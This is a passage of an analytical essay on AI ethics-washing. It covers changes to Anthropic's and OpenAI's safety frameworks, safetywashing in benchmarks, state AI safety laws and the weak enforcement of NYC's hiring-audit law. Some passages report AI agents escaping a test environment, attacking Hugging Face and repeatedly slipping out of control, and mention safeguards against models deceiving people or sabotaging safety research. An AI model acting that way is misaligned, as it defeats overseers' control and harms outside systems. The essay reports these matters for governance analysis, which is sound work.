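Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how far a framework can change. In the first version, which PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. The table draws on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

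| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind the models |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept the rule against training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, but replaced preset tests with a more general case that a model was far from the threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added thresholds, and dropped a promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level |
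| 2.2, May 2025 | Narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do; added regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research twice, and gave a trust that helps oversee the company the power to request outside reviews |

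Some of the early changes followed lapses that Anthropic had disclosed. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, according to Anthropic (2026). It judged the risk to be minimal. It then extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced staff to rush. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but it also meant that a similar delay would no longer be a breach.

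Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For instance, it recommends that any developer whose AI can automate AI research should protect its models even against well-resourced states. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet these recommendations alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This roughly means a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the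 risk, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but the original promise would have required it to pause.

Anthropic's main reason is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said another reason was that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments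 as a result.

There was some sign of this difficulty two weeks before the rewrite, when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. A company in that position can keep a strict rule and face a growing temptation to misjudge the evidence, or relax the rule and report the evidence more frankly.

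In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training would not accept a long pause. Gallagher thinks events proved them right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has given up hard barriers to release and will now rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He still credits the company for saying so openly, which he considers better than quietly breaking the commitment later.

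Anthropic was more open than Google had been about its weapons pledge. It described the old commitment, said it was changing and explained why. But it also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer paused while others raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the promise before anyone could learn whether it would have kept it. Its refusal to drop its limits for the Pentagon shows that it will accept large losses to keep some commitments, but pausing frontier development could have led to far larger ones.

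The new policy is better on disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and commission a yearly outside check on whether it followed its main procedures, though not on whether its decisions were safe. A risk report must have an outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The company's own officers, board or trust decide whether both conditions hold, although the trust can also ask for a review at any time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far.

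### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, concluded that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

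The reasoning is that if a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, blocking it in ChatGPT may inconvenience honest users without stopping anyone else. Anthropic's reasoning is similar, and a footnote in its policy had contained a similar exception since 2024.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revised framework included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The least careful company could end up setting everyone's standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 40%. Under the revised framework, OpenAI could cut its own to 45% and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with the same clause could then weaken its safeguards too.

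The condition about overall risk should prevent a cut that large. But OpenAI would judge whether the condition was met, and "meaningfully" is open to interpretation. The requirement to announce any adjustment is the most useful of the four because it is the only one outsiders could readily check.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's best-known safety promise looked much more precise. In July 2023 the company created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than humans. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work over four years.

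In May 2024 the superalignment team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power and that its allocation never came close to the promised 20%. In August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". That is a different promise, because it would let OpenAI count work that had never been the team's job, such as filtering harmful content.

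The documented evidence suggests that the original team did not get what OpenAI had led people to expect, but a breach of the exact words is harder to prove. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it owed 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly. If its total then grew to 1,000 units, 5 units would be 0.5% of the total. OpenAI could also have left most of the 20 units until the end of the four years, in July 2027. Only the company knows how much it had secured or what it has spent since. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii asks for a pause until OpenAI reinstates the commitment, among other measures.

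### When a better model looks like a safer one

Frameworks depend on tests, and companies also publish test scores as evidence that their models are safe. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how much of this evidence concerns safety. If scores on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) rise with general ability, a company can train a larger model, get a higher "safety" score and present the result as safety research. They call this safetywashing, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

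Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They combined the 12 scores into one capability score for each model, using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted mix of tests along which the models differ most. This mix captured about 71% of the variation between the models.
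3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

For the last step they used Spearman's correlation. If *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then without ties it equals

1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so the sum of the squared differences, Σ*d*², is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. The correlation can range from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

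The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them that strongly is hard to distinguish from another ability test. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low. In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
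| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as organ transplants | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
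| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. The choice of metric could matter as much as the subject. For example, two common metrics assess whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy across language models was 95.5%. The other metric measures only the error in the model's confidence, and its correlation with accuracy was 20.1%.

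A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever caused the improvement. But a better score isn't evidence that the company did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable, and the bottom rows of the table show that more capable models did worse on some dangers. *Safetywashing* describes a case of misuse in industry, in which Google DeepMind reported one version of a bias test as a safety metric, although the test's designers had included that version only for comparison and it had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

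Later work has extended the doubts to tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four such benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them asks a model to judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 out of 1 on this benchmark, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program would score this well because the measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records caught (here 100%) with the share of warnings that are correct (here 52.7%), and gives no direct credit for recognising safe records.

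The benchmarks also ranked models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of 18 models at not completing harmful tasks but last at recognising harmless records. A company could choose the benchmark on which its model scores well without inventing any results. Correlations across a few models can also mislead. In the same study, an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared when the researchers tested 18. *Safetywashing* used 26 models, which is a firmer basis, but they all date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed since.

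*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that they covered a broad range of risks with immature methods. Twenty-four measured only safety, so an agent that refused to do anything useful might score well. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than the far weaker GPT-2 only because it can help design weapons. Whether GPT-5 is dangerous in practice depends on who can use it and what safeguards surround it, which a score for the model alone does not capture.

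### California, New York and Illinois

Until 2026, no US law specifically penalized a company for ignoring its own safety framework. California changed this with the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments under the framework.

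Companies write most of the rules themselves, but a company that departs from its published framework or makes a misleading statement about complying with it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring such a case. Companies may change a framework if they publish the new version and justify any important change within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Unlike the New York and California laws, it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law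 firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

The voluntary frameworks helped shape these laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. This supports both Floridi's view that soft law can lead to binding rules and Ochigame's suspicion that it makes those rules milder. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then said in August 2026 that the law should go further (Fortune, 2026). One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

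### The first accusations

The Midas Project made its first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, after OpenAI classified a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High risk in cybersecurity. The group said this rating triggered a requirement in OpenAI's framework for extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI rejected this reading but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act independently for long periods. Gallagher notes that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure this ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the question before the model went on sale.

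In May OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal purposes. It describes how the company assesses four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It sorts models into tiers from 1 to 3. In September the Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. It had instead rated the two main models under its voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied.

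OpenAI could dispute parts of this complaint. It wrote that it would use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it defined none for harmful manipulation, so it could hardly have assigned one. For cyberattacks, readers could get similar information from the Critical rating. The complaint is strongest on loss of control, for which OpenAI defined three tiers, although it described most of them as exploratory. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. In July, OpenAI's experimental models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

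On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over that attack, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). But the title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about how carefully it contained and monitored its experiments. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and withheld details from investigators.

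No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the case succeeds, it could matter more for ethics-washing than a fine under SB 53 would, because a state would have used an ordinary law against deception to punish a company for reassuring statements about safety. Such a law can apply to voluntary promises as well as to documents written to satisfy a regulator.

### Promising less

If a law punishes a company for departing from its own safety framework, the company can comply by improving its conduct or by weakening the framework.

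Gallagher argues that companies are already using their weaker documents to comply with the law. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. The framework defines tiers of risk but, in Gallagher's account, attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed commitments stayed in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with its two frameworks. An audit might not help much, because a company can easily meet such undemanding terms. The fines are also small, since $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales at the $20 billion in annual revenue that Gallagher reports for Anthropic in early 2026.

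Companies have a reasonable case for keeping two documents. OpenAI says its voluntary framework lets it go beyond what the law requires. A company that could be fined for missing any published goal would have good reason to publish only easy ones. SB 53 also requires companies to explain how they set thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators, which limits how thin the legal document can be. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has argued that leaving the details open is a strength of the law, since the technology changes too fast for legislators to write the best standards into law.

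A company's safety commitments become misleading when it advertises an ambitious document but is legally bound only by a more modest one. A customer who reads about detailed safeguards on the company's website is unlikely to know which of them the law can enforce. Companies could reduce this risk by listing their commitments in one document and marking each as legally binding or voluntary.

Gallagher would no longer let the companies write the standards. In American accounting, an independent board writes the rules, a federal regulator oversees the board, and auditors check companies' accounts against the rules. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which governments would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Anthropic writes in its own policy that third parties should probably decide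 whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. In March 2026, however, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

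## New York City's law on bias audits in hiring

New York City's law on hiring software is more prescriptive than the American state laws on safety frameworks, which let AI developers write most of their own rules. Local Law 144 specifies what employers must measure and publish, and who must do the measuring. The City Council passed it in 2021, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call it the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. But employers can comply without hiring any more fairly, and they have run little risk by ignoring it.

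### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. Such a tool might rank résumés or score recorded interviews. Before using one, an employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must repeat the audit every year. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

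The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an employer to post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, with the number of applicants and the results for each group. The employer must also publish the date it began using the tool and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. These applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the rules do not require the employer to offer one.

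The auditor cannot have helped develop or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, but note that the law does not make clear whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement.

These penalties are for failing to audit, publish or give notice. Local Law 144 does not require an employer to stop using a tool, however bad the audit results are. One worked example in the department's notice is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and gives above-median scores to 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women. An employer that published those figures would comply with the law and could keep the tool. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, but other agencies enforce them.

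The law allows means–ends decoupling, since an employer can comply fully without changing how its hiring tool treats applicants.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The final rules limit this to three situations:

1. The employer relies on the tool's score, ranking or other simple output and nothing else.
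2. The employer considers other criteria too, but gives the output more weight than any of them.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgment.

Suppose two employers buy the same software, and its score counts for 40% of the decision at both. The first gives 30% each to an interview and to experience, so the law applies. The second gives 40% to the interview and 20% to experience. The score does not outweigh the interview, so the second employer needs no audit, although the software matters just as much to its applicants. Many employers have no written weights and can say that their recruiters treat the score as one factor among several.

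*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) examines the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, so they were not neutral observers. Civil society groups often wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test because it would let employers declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep it, and the department did. People who knew how the law came about told the researchers that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. But the department did not give industry everything it wanted, since its final draft widened the definition of machine learning.

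Limiting the audit requirement is reasonable, because an employer that gives a score little weight has less need of an audit. The limit may also encourage employers to rely less on software. But each employer decides for itself whether the requirement applies, using facts about its own hiring that outsiders cannot see, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

### The impact ratio

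The audits use a measure called the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool moves forward 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and does not settle a discrimination case either way. Local Law 144 does not mention the rule. The ratio reflects only one of the conflicting meanings of fairness, since a tool that makes no errors can still have a low ratio.

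Many tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers' cut-offs are often far from the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 18 men and 2 women, the ratio of actual selection rates is 0.11.

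### How pooled data can hide a gap

An auditor may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. In this example, two employers have opposite biases.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40, for women |
| Second employer | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.40, for men |
| Both together | 70 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 1.0 |

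Both employers could publish the ratio of 1.0. Under the department's rules, an employer may rely on other employers' data if it has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum for how much of the data must come from the employer. In one of their examples, an employer with three years of statistically significant data may still choose a pooled audit.

Pooling employers' data can also create a gap that no single employer has. Suppose one employer has 100 male and 20 female applicants and selects half of each group, while another has 20 male and 100 female applicants and selects a tenth of each. Together they select 52 of 120 men and 20 of 120 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.38.

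Allowing pooling makes sense because a new customer has no data and a small one has too little to separate bias from chance. A pooled audit can also give a fair idea of how a tool behaves on average. But a job applicant deals with one employer, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of a report's data came from the employer that posted it. They thought it likely that reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools by the vendor HireVue drew on the same analyses. Wright and colleagues believed that every employer had to publish a unique report, but under the department's notice, several employers may rely on the same audit if they contribute whatever data they have.

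### 391 employers and 18 reports

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues sent 155 students at Cornell University to look for audit reports and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The students searched the websites of 391 employers and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers in case the students had missed anything.

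The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of those 267 employers used tools that the law covers, so the roughly 95% that published no audit were not necessarily breaking the law. If only 14 employers used such tools, all of them published their audits, but if half of the 267 did, only about one in ten complied. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an investigator finds no evidence of compliance but cannot call it a breach, because the law may not apply. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document, and the right-hand column shows how the city's rules apply to each.

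| Possible explanation | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done and kept the results private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
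| It sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, because the audit summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit but attached a long disclaimer that its tool was not the kind the law covers.

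The published reports were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

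An employer with bad audit results has a financial reason not to publish them, because they could help someone sue it, and the law gives employers that publish honestly no protection from lawsuits. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that an employer estimates a 1% chance of paying the maximum fine if it hides the audit and a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $1 million if it publishes. Hiding the audit would then cost $5,475 a year on average, and publishing it would cost $50,000. Hiding the audit can look cheaper to any employer that believes the city is unlikely to act.

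### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours collecting every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they collected contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and type of job. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

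In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That result is closer than it seems to the Cornell study's, in which nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were that low. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for the sexes, seven for racial and ethnic groups, and 14 for combinations of the two. If 2.3% of all ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one.

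The more serious problem was missing information. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants outnumbered the known ones. Auditors leave such people out of the ratios. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the widest possible range for each group. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate lies between

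*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

At the lower end, all the applicants whose group is unknown belong to the group in question and the tool rejected them all, while at the upper end it selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.90. If there are another 40 applicants of unknown sex, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 32% to 61%. With the rate for men still at 50%, the ratio could be as low as 0.64 or as high as 1.21.

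By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the method's assumption is deliberately extreme, and it cannot hold for every group at once, because the same unknown applicants cannot belong to all of them. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which still makes a published ratio of 0.9 weaker evidence than it appears.

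The rules allow audits to use "test data" instead of data from real applicants when an employer has too little of its own, and 16% of the reports relied on test data. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores tend to give every group a ratio close to 1, regardless of how the real tool scores applicants.

Other gaps look more like plain breaches. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer started using the tool, a date the rules require employers to publish. Only 13 of the 25 reports they had from 2023 had a successor in 2024, though some employers may have stopped using their tools and the researchers may have missed some reports. Employers and auditors also tended to post a new report at the old web address, which erased the previous one.

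### Audit-washing

In 2022, the legal scholar Ellen Goodman and the researcher Julia Trehu warned of "audit-washing", in which an inadequate audit gives false assurance that a system meets legal or ethical standards. It is a form of ethics-washing that relies on the credibility of an outside check. New York's law made audit-washing easier because it requires a bias audit but does not define a pass or a fail.

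Vendors and auditors filled that gap themselves. One audit that used only test data came with a dashboard on which every result was green. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although Gerchick and colleagues could not find the number of applicants in each group in the public version. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. An employer that only posts its table of ratios is not audit-washing. The vendor came much closer to it, because it used a calculation about only sex and race to claim that its features were free of every kind of bias.

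Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors, between July 2023 and January 2024. Their accounts show how an audit can go wrong even when the auditor is honest. The law places its duties on the employer, but the vendor usually has the data, and some auditors had to press vendors hard to get it. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is roughly even. Others inferred race or sex from names, which the rules prohibit. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

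The interviewees also disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Many had existing relationships with the companies they audited, and some sold advice alongside the audit. American law bars the auditors of public companies from selling certain other services to the same clients, but Local Law 144 has no such rule. Two interviewees refused to call themselves auditors because they also helped clients prepare. An auditor's advice may well help a client fix a biased tool, but the hope of selling more advice also gives the auditor a reason not to upset the client, and the public cannot tell which influence was stronger.

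### The case for a weak law

Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed liked the law's aim but thought the law worked badly. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out "pretty awful" but makes the later ones possible. Another said audits had prompted clients to talk about responsible AI and to write down how their systems worked. Auditors have a commercial interest in laws that require audits, so their praise deserves somewhat less weight.

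Before 2023, job applicants and researchers could find very little about how particular hiring tools treated different groups. Gerchick and colleagues have now published the results of 116 audits in a form that anyone can analyse. The sample is biased, since employers with bad results had reason to keep them private, but it can still show that a problem exists. Even among these audits, which employers had chosen to publish, more than half contained a ratio low enough to draw a regulator's attention.

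The law also changed at least one employer's practice. The employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. It gave up a convenience, but this may not have helped applicants, because nobody audits the recruiters who replaced the software, and they may be more or less biased than it was.

A few changes would make the data much more useful. Both groups of researchers want employers to file their audits in a central public register, and Gerchick and colleagues would require this before an employer uses a tool. Wright and colleagues would also apply the law to any system that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers could then no longer avoid the law by describing their hiring process differently, which would remove most of the uncertainty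 about missing reports.

### The Comptroller's audit

The researchers' lists of published reports also helped expose the city's own failings. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

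The department had checked 32 companies whose audits appeared in the lists compiled by Cornell and the ACLU. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the department found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and conducted about a fifth of those whose reports Gerchick and colleagues collected.

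The 17 are only potential violations. But the comparison probably understates the problem, because all 32 companies had published something, so the sample excluded companies that used a tool and published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but two complaints are poor support for that view. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool without knowing that the employer used one, and those who tried to complain might not have reached the right office. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, only three went to the department. On one call, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

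Wright and colleagues had thought the department had no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. The department blamed a shortage of resources, but it had also made little use of the technical experts in another city office.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to give clearer instructions for complaints, track them properly, consult the city's technical experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The steps it declined to take were aimed at employers hidden by null compliance, whereas the accepted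 changes will help the department deal with the cases that reach it.

### New York and Illinois in 2026

The department gave that reply before its current commissioner, Sam Levine, took over. Levine came from the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, and has brought a more aggressive approach and more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). This makes fines under Local Law 144 more likely, but the department must also divide its attention among rules on sick leave, delivery workers' pay and consumer fraud. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

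The city is also working on a more concrete strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research on how algorithmic tools affect employees. If the study counts how many employers use hiring tools, and for which decisions, it could supply the figure that Wright and colleagues lacked.

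Illinois targets discrimination directly. Since 1 January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to tell people when they use it, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) explains. The law does not require employers to publish selection rates, so an applicant in Chicago who suspects a biased tool has a clearer right than one in New York but fewer numbers to prove the case. The New York applicant may find a table of ratios on the employer's website, but the employer can go on using the tool.

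## How the cases compare

New York City's hiring law was the only one of the seven cases that carried fines from the start, yet an employer could obey it without treating applicants any differently. The table compares all seven cases on the five questions.

| Case | Could an outsider detect a breach? | Who holds the evidence? | Who can stop a decision? | What follows a breach? | Who can change the text? |
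|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics principles, from 2016 | Almost never | The issuer | The issuer | Nothing | The issuer |
| EU ethics guidelines, 2019 | Rarely, because they set no thresholds | The company assessing itself | The company | Nothing | Not the company |
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Only whether it met and published summaries | Google | Google's reviewers and executives | Nothing | Google, which closed it after nine days |
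| Google's weapons pledge, 2018–2025 | Sometimes, if a contract became public | Google and its customers | Google | Nothing formal, but staff might protest | Google, which deleted it |
| White House commitments, 2023 | For some promises, such as safety reports | The companies | Each company | Nothing | No company alone |
| Safety frameworks, from 2023 | Sometimes, if the text gives a number | The developer | The developer's management | Nothing at first; since 2026, up to $1 million per violation in California | The developer |
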